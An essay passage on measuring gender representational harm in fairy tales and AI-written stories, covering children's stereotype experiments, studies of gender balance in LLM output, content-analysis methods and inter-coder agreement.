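Theory has probably advanced more than practice. Corvi and colleagues hold that the harm lies in reinforcing a social hierarchy, and that this happens as soon as the system produces the text. Their account explains why a portrayal is wrong, but it doesn't show how much a given bedtime story reinforces that hierarchy.

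*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 people who have to evaluate real products. They often couldn't use the published tests, because some didn't measure what they needed to know and practical or institutional obstacles ruled out others.

### Four questions to ask about a gap

For someone holding a number, the demand comes down to four questions:

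- Which group does the pattern put at a disadvantage?
- Who reads these texts, and what else do they read?
- By what route would reading them lead to harm?
- How serious would the harm be, and for how many people?

One finding is that cleaning makes up about four times as large a share of events for female characters in the fairy tales as for male ones. This could most obviously harm girls, who might learn that housework is their job. But boys might learn that it isn't theirs, which could leave them worse at looking after themselves. A folklorist who knows the period is at little risk, but a six-year-old who hears one of these tales every night has less to compare them with.

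The harm usually comes through beliefs. A child hears the stories, comes to link an activity with one gender, and then avoids it or keeps other children out of it. King, Scott and colleagues (2020) explain that playing with blocks, which children associate with boys, gives practice in spatial skills, while playing with dolls, which they associate with girls, gives practice in social and emotional skills. Children lose interest in toys they think are "for" the other gender, so both girls and boys can miss useful practice.

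A story can also harm women without changing anyone's beliefs. It can be insulting to them even if no reader believes its portrayal, much as a slur is insulting to someone who doesn't believe it. This is partly what Blodgett and colleagues mean by treating representational harm as harmful in its own right. Experiments on readers can test whether a story does harm by changing beliefs, but they can't show that its portrayal isn't insulting.

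### What two short stories did to children

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is the best-documented test of how text can do harm through beliefs. At a science center in the Pacific Northwest, researchers read two very short stories to each of 336 children aged 6 to 11. Each story had one girl and one boy who each loved an activity and grew up to build a life around it. One group heard about boys who liked math and girls who liked reading. A second group heard the same stories with the genders swapped. A third group heard stories about swimming and tennis instead.

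The children then sorted pictures of boys and girls, and spoken words about math and reading, by pressing one of two buttons. "Math" shared a button with "boy" in one round and with "girl" in the other. A child who responds faster when "boy" and "math" share a button gets a score above zero, which psychologists take as a sign of an automatic association between the two. The results below are for the 318 children with usable scores.

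| Stories | Children | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Boys like math, girls like reading | 100 | 0.20 |
| Swimming and tennis | 115 | 0.10 |
| Girls like math, boys like reading | 103 | 0.02 |

The two math groups differed by about half a standard deviation (0.49), a fairly large effect for a few minutes of listening. If we picked one child at random from each group, the child who had heard the stereotypical stories would have the stronger stereotype about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect.

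The comparisons with the swimming and tennis group are less reliable, because the researchers tested this third group a few months after the others and didn't randomly assign children to it. Relative to this group, the stereotypical stories seem to have strengthened the stereotype by 0.30 standard deviations. The effect of the swapped stories was 0.21, which wasn't statistically significant.

The stories didn't detectably change how strongly children associated *themselves* with math, or their own ratings of how good they were at math and how much they liked it. So the experiment supports the first step of the route, from stories to associations, but not the next one, from associations to how a child sees herself. It didn't test what children went on to do.

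Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the children took the test right after the stories. In research on racial bias cited by Block and colleagues, the effects of several brief exercises on adults had vanished within 24 hours, but television programs that countered stereotypes reduced children's bias for up to four weeks. The effects of repeated stories might add up, or each might fade before the next story.

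They knew of only one earlier experiment on changing children's implicit gender stereotypes. In that study, six-year-old girls showed a weaker stereotype after coloring in a picture of a girl succeeding at math and a boy failing. Boys didn't, and a picture suggesting the reverse didn't significantly strengthen the stereotype. The two studies' results differ on whether boys are affected and whether stereotypical material strengthens the stereotype.

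Every story had one girl and one boy, so girls were 50% of the characters both in the stories that strengthened the stereotype and in the ones that weakened it. The portrayal gap was also equally large in both, with one gender always doing the math. Someone could not have predicted from either number which way the children's scores would move without also knowing which gender children already associate with math.

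The experiment provides no evidence on whether a shortage of female characters does harm, since none of its stories had one.

### Equal totals, unequal parts

Suppose a collection has ten servants and ten rulers. Women are eight of the servants and two of the rulers.

| | Women | Men | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants | 8 | 2 | +60 points |
| Rulers | 2 | 8 | −60 points |
| All characters | 10 | 10 | 0 |

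A publisher could truthfully advertise that half the characters in this collection are women, even though the odds of being a servant are 4 to 1 for a woman and 1 to 4 for a man. The odds ratio is 16, larger than the ratio for any single type of event that stood out in the fairy tales.

The two gaps cancel because one is positive and the other negative. Averaging their sizes without the signs gives 60 points, which describes the collection much better. But that figure still doesn't show whether most of the rulers are men or women. It would be the same if women were eight of the rulers and two of the servants, and a critic who cares about women's status would react very differently to that collection.

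Something similar can happen with AI-written stories. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, had three models write 24 very short stories about people in each of 25 groups of occupations. All three models gave women 51.5% of the characters overall. But women and men were equal, at 12 each, in only 32% to 44% of the occupation groups, depending on the model, and women outnumbered men in most of the others.

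Those percentages make the imbalance look worse than it is, because the measure treats 13 women and 11 men as unequal, just like 24 women and no men. If a coin toss had decided each character's gender, only about 16% of the groups would have had exactly 12 women and 12 men. The models came closer to parity than that, perhaps because they wrote all 24 stories in one go and the prompt told them to give each character a gender and an ethnicity.

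The overall gender figure hid much larger differences between combinations of gender and ethnicity. Two genders and four broad ethnic categories give eight combinations, so an equal share would be 12.5% each. Even with a prompt for equal and balanced proportions, the most common combination averaged 1.8 to 2 times its equal share, and the least common 0.5 to 0.65 times. A near-even split between women and men can still include hardly any women from one of the four categories.

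### More women, described differently

Mickel and colleagues studied AI-written biographies and personas in which women outnumbered men. They tested whether a model changes only the pronoun when an engineer is a woman, or also describes a different kind of engineer.

First they asked for, say, an engineer without mentioning gender, and used pronouns and titles to sort the results into women and men. For each gender, they found the words that were unusually common in its descriptions. Then they asked explicitly for a woman engineer and for a man engineer, and made the same kind of word lists, *W* and *M*. They left pronouns off all the lists. To compare a list *S* from the first step with a list *T* from the second, they took each word in *S*, found the most similar word in *T*, and averaged the distances:

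$$d(S,T) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\ \min_{t \in T}\ \bigl(1 - \cos(v_s, v_t)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{score}(S) = d(S,W) - d(S,M)$$

A negative score means the words in *S* are closer to the ones the model uses when someone asks for a woman. If the women engineers' words are on average 0.3 from *W* and 0.5 from *M*, their score is −0.2. If only the pronouns varied, women and men would have about the same score.

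They didn't. In every occupation and model tested, women's words were closer to *W* and men's were closer to *M*. The separation was stronger on average in GPT-4o-mini than in the older GPT-3.5, though GPT-4o-mini also wrote more women. (These models are now several generations old.)

Words related to empathy and yoga were typical of descriptions of women across many occupations, and words related to sports and basketball were typical of descriptions of men. The words "woman" and "female" also distinguished descriptions of women, but no equivalent words distinguished those of men, which suggests that the models treated men as the default. An earlier version of the paper also found more words about appearance for women.

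Some of these words have a clear link to harm. If nearly every woman engineer is described as empathetic and men engineers seldom are, readers are learning an old stereotype in a new setting. The link is harder to follow for "awards", "inspire", "advocate" and "diversity", which were also typical of the descriptions of women and which the researchers also count as harmful. They argue that praise for individual success hides the obstacles that women face, and that "advocate" and "diversity" make women responsible for fixing those obstacles.

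That may be right, but a critic would surely also have objected if the awards had gone mostly to men. When either result would count as harm, the word list provides little support for the charge, and settling it would take evidence about readers. Also, not every difference matched a stereotype, since words about family were more typical of men in the earlier version.

Mickel and colleagues warn that raising the number of women without changing the descriptions may spread the stereotypes further. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of surgeons and stereotypes half of the women. If the number of women rises from 20 to 80, the number who are stereotyped rises from 10 to 40, and so does the number who aren't. Whether readers are worse off depends on whether the harm from 30 more stereotyped women outweighs the good from 30 more without the stereotype, and the study has no data on that. The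 warning is a good reason to check the descriptions, but not to prefer a model that writes about fewer women.

### Rare portrayals and null results

A balanced total can also hide harmful portrayals when they are rare. Imagine 1,000 stories with 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys. In three of the stories, a father sells his daughter, and the narrator treats this as a happy ending. If an editor deleted those three girls, the share of girls would fall from 50% to 49.9%, so removing the worst portrayals would move the total slightly further from parity. An odds ratio for "being sold" wouldn't help either, because three cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

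The other 997 stories don't make one of those three any milder for a child who hears it, though. Averages suit harms that build up gradually, such as the effect of reading story after story in which the surgeon is a man. When a single text can do harm, the relevant measure is how many people will read it. If a million readers each got one story from this collection, about 3,000 of them would get one of the three.

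People also treat a result that isn't statistically significant as proof that there is no effect. For example, the effect of Block and colleagues' swapped stories relative to the swimming and tennis group was 0.21 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.06 to 0.48. The experiment therefore can't establish whether stories about girls who like math reduce stereotypes.

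The same goes for age. The stories had a clear effect on children under about nine and no significant effect on older ones, but the difference between the two age groups wasn't significant. The result therefore doesn't show that older children are immune, because the stories may have had a smaller effect on them that the study was too small to detect. Research on racial attitudes that Block and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern, with stories changing the attitudes of older children only.

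A null result is reassuring only if every plausible effect is too small to worry about. This is rare in research on readers, because narrowing the range of plausible effects that much requires studying many children.

### Counting what is easy, then aiming for it

Blodgett and colleagues warned that researchers may measure what is convenient instead of what is most worrying. Their table fits that warning, since calculating a stereotype score for a set of embeddings is much easier than finding out who lost a job.

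Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, show what a convenient measure can miss. They had five models write 148,082 simple children's stories. Some prompts asked only for a story, and others also named one or more traits, most of which psychologists have linked to a gender stereotype, such as aggressiveness or gossiping. The researchers then counted gendered words in each story, using a list of 14,255 such words and names, and calculated:

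$$\text{gap} = \text{male share of gendered words} - \text{female share}$$

With no trait in the prompt, four of the five models had a male lead of 0.39 to 0.47. GPT-4o's was 0.43, or roughly 72% male words and 28% female. The fifth and smallest model was close to even, but it wrote the worst stories. GPT-4o-mini was among the four, although most of the biographies it wrote for Mickel and colleagues were about women.

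Adding a stereotypically feminine trait to the prompt generally produced more female words, and adding a masculine one produced more male words. When a prompt combined one of each, the effects largely canceled out. For GPT-4o, a single feminine trait cut the gap from 0.43 to about 0.23. Because the models initially produced more male words than female ones, the paper describes narrowing the gap as mitigating bias.

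On this measure, a model scores as less biased when someone asks it for a story about gossiping. Unflattering feminine traits moved the gap toward women by 0.32 on average. A company could therefore improve its score by having its model write more stories about girls who gossip. Developers may also select for such stories without noticing, if they keep whichever version of a model has the smallest gap.

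Masoudian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't identify which character has the trait. A story about a boy who spreads rumors about three girls would count as mostly female. The measure suits the researchers' purpose, which was to learn how a trait affects the gender balance of a whole story. But it would be a mistake to use it to judge whether the stories are good for girls, because that depends on who gossips and how the story portrays the gossip.

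Trying to improve one score can also worsen another. Dimgba and colleagues tried to reduce bias by asking each model to explain its uneven results and then adding the explanation to the prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of occupation groups with exactly equal numbers of women and men rose from 44% to 84%. With GPT-4 Turbo, ethnic balance improved, but that share fell from 40% to 32%, and women outnumbered men in all the other groups.

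A developer who trains a model to do well on one test may not improve its rank on others. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten tests on ten leading models and finds that the tests rank the models differently.

### When women are the majority

Women outnumber men in many AI-written biographies and stories about jobs, often by two to one or more. People disagree about whether this is a bias, a correction of one, or neither, and each answer depends on assumptions beyond the percentages themselves.

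People who call a gender gap bias need a standard that applies in both directions. If a set of invented people would be unfair with 70% men, it is also unfair with 70% women. Dimgba and colleagues take this view when they set equal shares as the target, partly because they think this target neutralizes historical bias. The standard is simple and hard to manipulate, but it assumes that a surplus of men does the same harm as an equal surplus of women.

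Someone who judges harm by social hierarchies, as Corvi and colleagues do, would reject that assumption. Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs*, found that GPT-4 overrepresented culturally dominant religious and caste groups far beyond their share of the population, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. That surplus adds to an advantage these groups already have, whereas women have no existing advantage in surgery for a surplus of women surgeons to add to.

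Being visible isn't always an advantage. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* counts both under-exposure and over-exposure as representational harms, and *Image Cropping on Twitter* cites Ruha Benjamin's point that people of color suffer from both at once. If a model makes nearly every nurse and receptionist a woman, women become more visible in jobs where they were already highly visible, and boys see even fewer men doing that work.

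The case for calling the surplus a correction is that people also read text that AI didn't write. Suppose half of the characters a child meets come from old tales in which 31% are female, which is the female share of events in the 278 fairy tales. The other half would have to be 69% female for the child to meet equal numbers. That is within the range Chen and colleagues found for main characters in AI-written stories about jobs. But if old tales supply only a fifth of the characters, the rest would need to be about 55% female, and 80% would be far too many. The right size for a correction depends on what else people read, which varies a lot and which the model's developer doesn't know.

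A correction should also be largest where women were missing. The surplus that Mickel and colleagues found doesn't follow that pattern very well. The models added women to many mostly male occupations, but they also raised women's share in occupations that were already mostly female, often to above 90%. According to the earlier version of the paper, they barely changed it for plumbers, carpenters and technicians. The researchers suspect that developers intervened to increase the number of women, but they can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't published details of how it trained GPT-4o-mini.

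The surplus could also be neither, and simply be a quirk of training that leaves nobody worse off. A person who asks for one sample biography of a dentist probably doesn't care about the dentist's gender and can specify it if they do. This view is plausible for a single request, but less so for a publisher who generates a thousand career profiles for schools.

It would be wrong if the same tendency affected decisions about real people. Mickel and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini favored female candidates in hiring tasks, and another in which GPT-3.5 suggested higher salaries for men. Either result would be allocative harm, to men in the first case and to women in the second. The biographies can't show whether a model favors one gender in such decisions, so anyone who wants to use it for hiring has to test it on hiring tasks.

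For text that many people will read, the verdict should probably differ by occupation. Extra women among surgeons and engineers are easier to defend as a correction, at least if the descriptions are decent. Pushing receptionists from mostly women to almost all women is hard to defend on any of these grounds except that nobody is affected. A single figure for women's share across all jobs combines these two cases, and it would look more balanced if the model also made every plumber a man.

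## Reading the texts alongside the counts

A count of characters in each job shows how many of the surgeons in a set of stories are women, but someone has to read the stories to learn whether they portray those surgeons as admirable or ridiculous. The same is true of the 278 fairy tales in which Toro Isaza and colleagues found that defying authority skewed toward female characters more strongly than any other type of event. That result could come from tales that celebrate disobedient daughters or from tales that punish them as a warning.

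### What a list of verbs leaves out

The meaning of "Little Red Riding Hood" depends heavily on its ending. Alison Lurie, a scholar of children's literature at Cornell University, compared several versions in The New York Review of Books in 1970. In Charles Perrault's version, the wolf eats the girl and her grandmother, and the story ends there. In the Brothers Grimm's, a woodman arrives and rescues them. Sentimental editors have him arrive before the wolf has eaten anybody, and he only chases it away. A list of the girl's actions would look much the same for all three, but Perrault's version is a grim warning and the sentimental one has hardly any danger in it.

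A reader can also tell whose opinion a word expresses. If "wicked" appears next to a stepdaughter, the narrator may think she is wicked, or only her stepmother may. Irony can reverse a word's meaning, as with the pet names that Torvald gives Nora in *A Doll's House*. A text can also describe an event without using the verb that names it. Toro Isaza and colleagues mention that a storyteller may describe a kidnapping as one character picking up another and running away, so a software search for "kidnap" would miss it.

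Scholars who practice critical discourse analysis look closely at choices of this kind. They examine the wording of a text for its assumptions about who has power over whom. Take three invented sentences about one wedding:

- The king gave his daughter to the hunter.
- The princess married the hunter.
- The hunter won a bride.

The princess acts only in the second. In the first she is a gift and in the third a prize, and none of them mentions whether anyone asked her. The fairy-tale software would pick up part of this, since it records whether a character is the subject or the object of a verb, but it can't record that the texts leave out whether she was asked. But a scholar who reads this closely can't get through many tales, which is the main reason Toro Isaza and colleagues give for using software.

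### Berelson against Kracauer

Social scientists argued about this in 1952, when Bernard Berelson published what Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, calls the first general textbook on the method. Berelson defined content analysis as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description" of manifest content, meaning what a text plainly states. He wanted to leave out latent content, which lies beneath the surface. Kuckartz, in *Qualitative Content Analysis* (2019), explains the distinction with two of Berelson's examples. Readers of a short newspaper report about a train accident will agree on what it means, so they can sort its contents into categories reliably. Readers of a modern poem probably won't agree, because so much of its content is latent.

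The restriction suited the work researchers were doing. Content analysis had grown during the Second World War through American research on propaganda. According to the encyclopedia entry *Content Analysis*, Berelson found only one theoretical model in wide use, in which a sender tries to influence a mass audience on a controversial issue. Fairy tales fit that model badly because they have passed through many tellers and editors with different purposes.

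The German sociologist and journalist Siegfried Kracauer replied in his essay "The Challenge of Qualitative Content Analysis". He treated manifest and latent content as two ends of a continuum and argued that real texts mix them. A researcher who studies only the manifest content will often miss what the study was meant to find.

Kracauer also criticized the scales on which researchers rated texts, such as one from "very favorable" to "very unfavorable". The distance between "favorable" and "very favorable" is arbitrary, and a single label can cover treatments that differ in important ways. Researchers then calculate precise statistics from these uncertain ratings, and the result can be less accurate than the original reading.

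The fairy-tale study has this problem in its class for defying authority, which includes both "disobey" and "usurp". The study reports the odds ratio for the class to one decimal place, but the underlying count treats a girl who stays out after dark and a duke who steals a throne as one event each.

The abstract of Kracauer's essay proposes that qualitative analysis may be more fruitful in some stages of research on international communications, but he wasn't against counting. Hempe's *Imagination und Genauigkeit* describes Kracauer's position as a mediating one, a "disciplined subjectivity".

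On the question of bias, Kracauer's view of what to study is stronger than Berelson's. Whether a narrator approves of a disobedient daughter is latent content, and it is most of what a worried parent wants to know. But Berelson's concern about agreement between readers still applies. If two people read the same tale and reach opposite conclusions, a researcher can't just report one of them as a fact about the tale.

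Kuckartz suggests a way to combine the approaches using a grid, which here would have a row for each character and a column for each category, such as cleaning, crying and defiance. Content analysts usually work down the columns, as the fairy-tale study does when it adds up all the cleaning. Kuckartz recommends also going back to the passages behind each cell and reading across the rows to summarize each character. Cinderella's row would show that the girl who sweeps also defies her stepmother by going to the ball.

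### What the counters reply

People who rely on counts can fairly object that readers tend to quote passages that suit their argument, and that nobody can read thousands of texts with equal care.

Jonathan Gottschall, a literary scholar who wants his field to adopt the methods of science, worked with co-authors to count references to male and female attractiveness in 90 collections of folktales from 13 cultural areas. This was a much wider comparison than a critic could make from a few favorite tales. Across those areas, information about looks was much more common for female characters. The researchers took this as evidence that the emphasis on female beauty comes from evolution and not from Western culture.

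The 278 fairy tales average about 2,500 words each, or roughly 700,000 in total, which one person could read in about 47 hours at 250 words a minute. Muthukumarana and colleagues collected 62,873 bedtime stories from AI models, and at 150 words per story, these would take over 600 hours to read at the same speed. The amount of text is therefore a decent reason not to read all the bedtime stories but a poor reason not to read all the fairy tales, although coding a tale by hand takes much longer than reading it.

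Counting doesn't prevent convenient choices either, because someone still has to choose the corpus. Donald Haase, a fairy-tale scholar, makes this case against the study of attractiveness in *Decolonizing Fairy-Tale Studies*. The method needed digital texts, and 60 of the 90 collections were free and out of copyright. The researchers reported that Westerners, usually men, had collected, edited or translated about 60% of the sample between 1860 and 1930. One of the four collections for the Middle East was Richard Burton's English *Arabian Nights*, which a later translator called more of a "colorful and entertaining concoction" than a true translation. If Victorian editors added compliments to heroines in tales from both India and Arabia, the researchers would find the same pattern everywhere and mistake the editors' taste for human nature.

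Haase criticizes the researchers for acknowledging possible Western bias as a limitation and then treating the texts in bulk anyway, not for using statistics. The same caution applies to the fairy tales in FairytaleQA, which also came from a free online library of mostly older books.

### Readers disagree too

The best-known argument about women in fairy tales began with Lurie's article, "Fairy Tale Liberation". Lurie thought that traditional tales were among the few classic children's stories that a radical feminist would approve of. Gretel, not Hansel, defeats the witch. The most useful helpers are fairy godmothers and wise women, and older men tend to be stupid giants or spiteful dwarfs. Lurie also pointed out that the storytellers who gave the Grimms and their followers these tales were most often women.

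Marcia Lieberman disagreed in her 1972 essay "Some Day My Prince Will Come". According to Carterhaugh School's *Feminist Fairy Tales?*, the reply is that the tales with powerful women are obscure, while the famous heroines sleep or get eaten. Lieberman looked especially at which behavior the tales reward in girls and which gets them into trouble, and concluded that the tales train girls for a passive role.

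The two critics' reading overlapped somewhat. Lieberman worked from *The Blue Fairy Book*, according to *be princess at all times* (2012), a post on a fairy-tale blog. That book is one of Andrew Lang's collections, which Lurie had ranked first among the best general ones for older children.

Even a single tale can support both sides. Gretel kills the witch, as Lurie says. But a later article in The New York Review of Books, discussing the work of the folklorist Ruth Bottigheimer, points out that Hansel's first words in the Grimms' version are "Quiet, Gretel". It adds that male characters speak most and longest in the Grimms' tales, and that spells silence many more girls than boys.

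Part of the disagreement between Lurie and Lieberman comes from treating two different claims as one. Lurie's claim is that strong heroines exist, which a few good examples are enough to show. In 1980 Lurie published 16 of them from neglected European collections to show that folktales had always had great heroines, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Heroines with elan all their own* reported. Lieberman's claim is about what children usually hear, so rediscovered tales can't refute it, however many there are. The editor Ethel Johnston Phelps spent three years going through thousands of tales for brave and clever heroines and found enough for two books, according to Time's *Feminist Folk and Fairy Tales*. That result supports both Lurie's claim that such heroines exist and Lieberman's that they are uncommon.

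The share of tales with a strong heroine can differ greatly from the share of readings that include one. Suppose 30 out of 100 tales have a strong heroine, but ten famous tales account for 90% of all readings, and only one of those ten has a strong heroine. Then a child hearing a bedtime story will encounter a strong heroine only about 12% of the time. FairytaleQA selected popular tales, which makes it a better guide to Lieberman's question than to Lurie's, but the study gave "Cinderella" no more weight than a tale with a tenth of the readers.

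In *Where have all the folk heroines gone?* (1982), the folktale collector James Riordan tries to explain how certain tales became famous. Riordan starts with a count of titles. Among the Grimms' tales, 81 titles feature males and 25 feature females, compared with 65 and 22 for Joseph Jacobs's British tales and 34 and 16 for Hans Christian Andersen's. Riordan blames nineteenth-century collectors and publishers for fitting the tales to middle-class ideas about women, and reports finding plenty of bold heroines in British folktales that had fallen out of use. Two publishers told Riordan that a collection of such tales might upset parents and librarians, which is anecdotal but direct evidence of how tales are selected.

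Title counts don't measure how much a character does in the story. "Sleeping Beauty" counts as a female title, although its heroine is unconscious for much of the plot.

Riordan also shows how hard it can be to blame the right person. In the *Arabian Nights*, a prince recites verses against women, and Riordan praises Burton as the only modern translator to let the princess answer in kind. Haase distrusts Burton's translation because of its embellishments, but Riordan traces the princess's reply to a fifteenth-century version. A reader who had only the English could not tell whether Burton had restored her reply or invented it.

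Haase (2000), in *Feminist Fairy-Tale Scholarship*, surveyed the thirty years after Lurie's article and described how scholars moved toward a "more complex and nuanced understanding" of gender in the tales, paying more attention to who had told, written and edited each one. For example, women who wrote fairy tales in France, Germany and England between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries often challenged the gender norms of men's tales, but their work didn't always get into the popular collections.

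The choice of tales could also affect the result on defiance. The article about Bottigheimer describes Scandinavian heroines as spunkier and less downtrodden than German ones. FairytaleQA has 84 Scandinavian tales and 18 German ones, so a corpus of the Grimms' tales might have fewer defiant daughters. Toro Isaza and colleagues wanted to compare cultures but found their samples too small.

### A procedure for reading

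A researcher can avoid the worst habits of both sides by deciding in advance what to read and how to record it. For a corpus like the fairy tales, the researcher could work in this order.

1. **Choose the passages.** Take some from the tales that contribute most to the gap, some from tales near the average, and some that go against the pattern, such as sons who clean. Add cases that the software couldn't classify. The fairy-tale study left about 10% of verbs without a category, and it couldn't give every character a gender. Draw at random within each group, so that nobody can pick favorites.
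2. **Write a codebook.** This is a set of written rules for sorting the passages, with examples and borderline cases.
3. **Have at least two people apply it separately.** They shouldn't know the scores, since a reader who has heard that a tale is heavily stereotyped will probably find stereotypes in it.
4. **Measure how well they agree.**
5. **Discuss the disagreements, and keep those that have good reasons behind them.**
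6. **Revise the categories and count again.**

Passages chosen in this way are good for finding what the categories miss, but not for estimating how common something is. If 15 of the 20 most lopsided tales present obedience as a girl's main virtue, the share in the whole collection could still be far below 75%. Estimating that share requires a separate random sample.

A codebook entry for defying authority might read like this:

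- **Include:** a character knowingly acts against the order or strong wish of someone with power over them.
- **Exclude:** a character only thinks about doing so, breaks a rule by accident, or can't resist a spell.
- **Record:** who is defied, the character's reason, what happens to the character as a result, and whether the narrator seems to approve.

The last item is latent content, the kind Berelson wanted to exclude. Readers can still code it if the rules say what counts as evidence, such as a comment from the narrator or a reward that follows directly from the act. Kuckartz thinks agreement depends on precise definitions and training, and he gives an example of interpretation that goes beyond them. Frederick II of Prussia had "Sans, Souci." written on his palace, and a cultural scholar wrote a 92-page book, partly as a parody, about what the comma means. The book may be brilliant, but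 a second reader would be very unlikely to reach the same answer.

### How much agreement is enough?

Suppose two people read 100 scenes of defiance and decide whether the narrator approves of each one.

| | B: approves | B: disapproves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: approves** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| **A: disapproves** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 scenes. But two people who assigned labels at random would agree fairly often too. Each reader chose "approves" 60% of the time, so by chance both would choose it for 36% of the scenes (0.6 × 0.6), and both would choose "disapproves" for 16% (0.4 × 0.4). The expected agreement is therefore 52%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond that, as a share of how far they could have got:

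$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.58$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the expected agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By one common rule of thumb, anything from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". A kappa of 0.58 is respectable for a hard question, such as whether a narrator approves, but it would be worryingly low for an easy one, such as whether a character is sweeping the floor.

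Kappa can be low even when readers agree on most scenes. If both readers choose "approves" for 90 of the 100 scenes and agree on 90 scenes overall, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. Kappa is low here because the readers agree on only about half of the few disapproving scenes, which are the hard ones to judge. It's best to publish the full table of both readers' choices, so that others can see where they disagree.

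Kappa is also less precise when it is based on fewer passages. With 100 scenes, a kappa of 0.58 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.75. The fairy tales contain only 21 scenes of defiance, and with that many the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.9.

The readers should calculate kappa before they discuss anything, because discussion will make them agree more. Some disagreements are slips, as when one reader overlooked a sentence, and the readers can correct those. In others, both readers understood the tale but weigh it differently. Making them vote would produce a cleaner dataset but lose the finding that the tale supports two readings.

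Researchers should also calculate agreement between readers separately for scenes with female characters and scenes with male characters. If readers agree about disobedient sons but disagree about disobedient daughters, the rules may be vague in a way that affects only one gender. Researchers can also give some readers a copy with the genders swapped, to see whether the same act seems bold in a prince but willful in a princess.

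A researcher who revises the categories until they fit the passages already read may end up with categories that fit other tales poorly. The final count should therefore include a separate result for tales that nobody read while making the revisions.

### Studies that combine the two

*Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (Gala, Khursheed and colleagues, 2020) shows that a little reading can improve on a score. A trope is a recurring pattern in stories, such as the evil genius, and fans have collected about 30,000 of them on the website TV Tropes. The researchers scored each trope by how female the gendered words in its description and examples were, compared with the website as a whole. When they looked at the tropes about evil, they found that those that leaned male were varied, including evil armies and evil corporations, while those that leaned female were mostly about sex,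 with names such as "evil is sexy".

The scores alone would have shown only that some kinds of evil lean female and others male. But the researchers don't report that several people inspected the tropes independently, so another team might have grouped them differently. The fans who write the entries also decide what goes in. Of 256 contributors who gave personal details, 64% were male and the median age was 20.

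More recently, Muthukumarana and colleagues (2026) used readers to test the counts themselves for AI-written bedtime stories, and Finkley and colleagues (2026) did the same for stories about talking animals. In both cases, reading a small sample showed which numbers to trust. Neither check was a full interpretation of the stories. Readers of the bedtime stories, for instance, could say which of two stories had more ambition and control, but their ratings don't explain how the stories conveyed these qualities.

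A language model can apply a codebook to every passage in a corpus, so it seems to offer careful reading of as much text as a count can cover. The researcher can test whether it does this for a particular codebook in the same way they would test a human reader. The model gets the same passages and rules as the people, but not the scores, and the researcher calculates its kappa with each person. If two people reach 0.58 with each other, a model that reaches about 0.58 with both of them is doing as well as another person would.

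That comparison has some traps that don't arise with people, or not as badly:

- A model has probably seen famous tales and decades of criticism about them, so it may repeat what critics say about Cinderella instead of judging the passage. Changing the names and setting helps to detect this.
- The wording of the instructions can change the answers. Gao and Kreiss found that models chose different pronouns when a prompt drew attention to gender, and a codebook about gender stereotypes certainly does that.
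- Running the same model twice doesn't produce two independent readers. A kappa of 0.95 between the runs shows that the model is consistent, but it could be making the same mistake each time.

Even when a model passes, it is best to have it do most of the coding and have people read the extreme cases and those where the model is least certain. If the corpus is AI-written, the coding should be done by a different model from the one that wrote it, because a model might fail to flag habits it shares with the stories.

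### Two daughters who refuse to marry

To explain the result on defiance, Toro Isaza and colleagues cite the Japanese tale "The Bamboo-Cutter and the Moon-Child" and the Native American tale "Leelinau, the Lost Daughter".

In the Japanese tale from Ozaki's *Japanese Fairy Tales*, an old man finds a tiny girl inside a bamboo stem and raises her as his daughter. She becomes famous for her beauty, and five knights wait outside the house for months to marry her. Her foster father begs her to choose one. She replies that she would do anything for him, but that she doesn't want to marry and that a man she hardly knows might change his mind later. She then agrees to marry any knight who can bring her the treasure she asks of him. All five fail. One buys an ordinary bowl from a temple and claims that it was Buddha's. Another has six jewelers make a fake magic branch but doesn't pay them, and they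 expose him when they come to ask her for their wages.

Next the Emperor summons her. She refuses to see his messenger, despite her father's pleas, and warns that she will vanish if anyone forces her to go. When the Emperor comes in person and tries to take her away, she begins to fade, and he promises to leave her free. They stay friendly and exchange poems. At the end her people come from the moon and take her home, though she tells her father that she doesn't want to leave him.

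The princess defies an emperor, and she mostly puts off her father rather than disobeying him. She does it to avoid marrying men she has no reason to trust, and the knights' cheating proves her right. She suffers at the end, but not for refusing to marry. The moon people explain that she had come to earth as a punishment for a "grave fault", which the tale never describes and which she committed before she met any of the suitors. Only one character blames her for her demands, a knight who caught a bad cold looking for a dragon, and the narrator plainly finds him ridiculous.

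In *The Indian Fairy Book*, Leelinau is a hunter's daughter who spends her days in a sacred wood that other people avoid. Her parents disapprove but are afraid to stop her. They accept a much older warrior as her suitor, and when she declines, they take this for shyness and set a date. In the wood, a voice from a pine tree calls itself her lover and urges her to leave men, who are "false and cruel". On the eve of the wedding she dresses in her best clothes, tells her parents she is going to meet the Chieftain of the Green Plume, and thanks them for all they have done for her. They think this is her fanciful way of agreeing to the marriage. She runs into the wood, and they never see her again, although fishermen later catch sight of her with her fairy lover.

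Her farewell is a good test of how well software handles irony. She sounds grateful and obedient, and her parents believe her, but a reader who has read what happened in the wood knows that she is running away.

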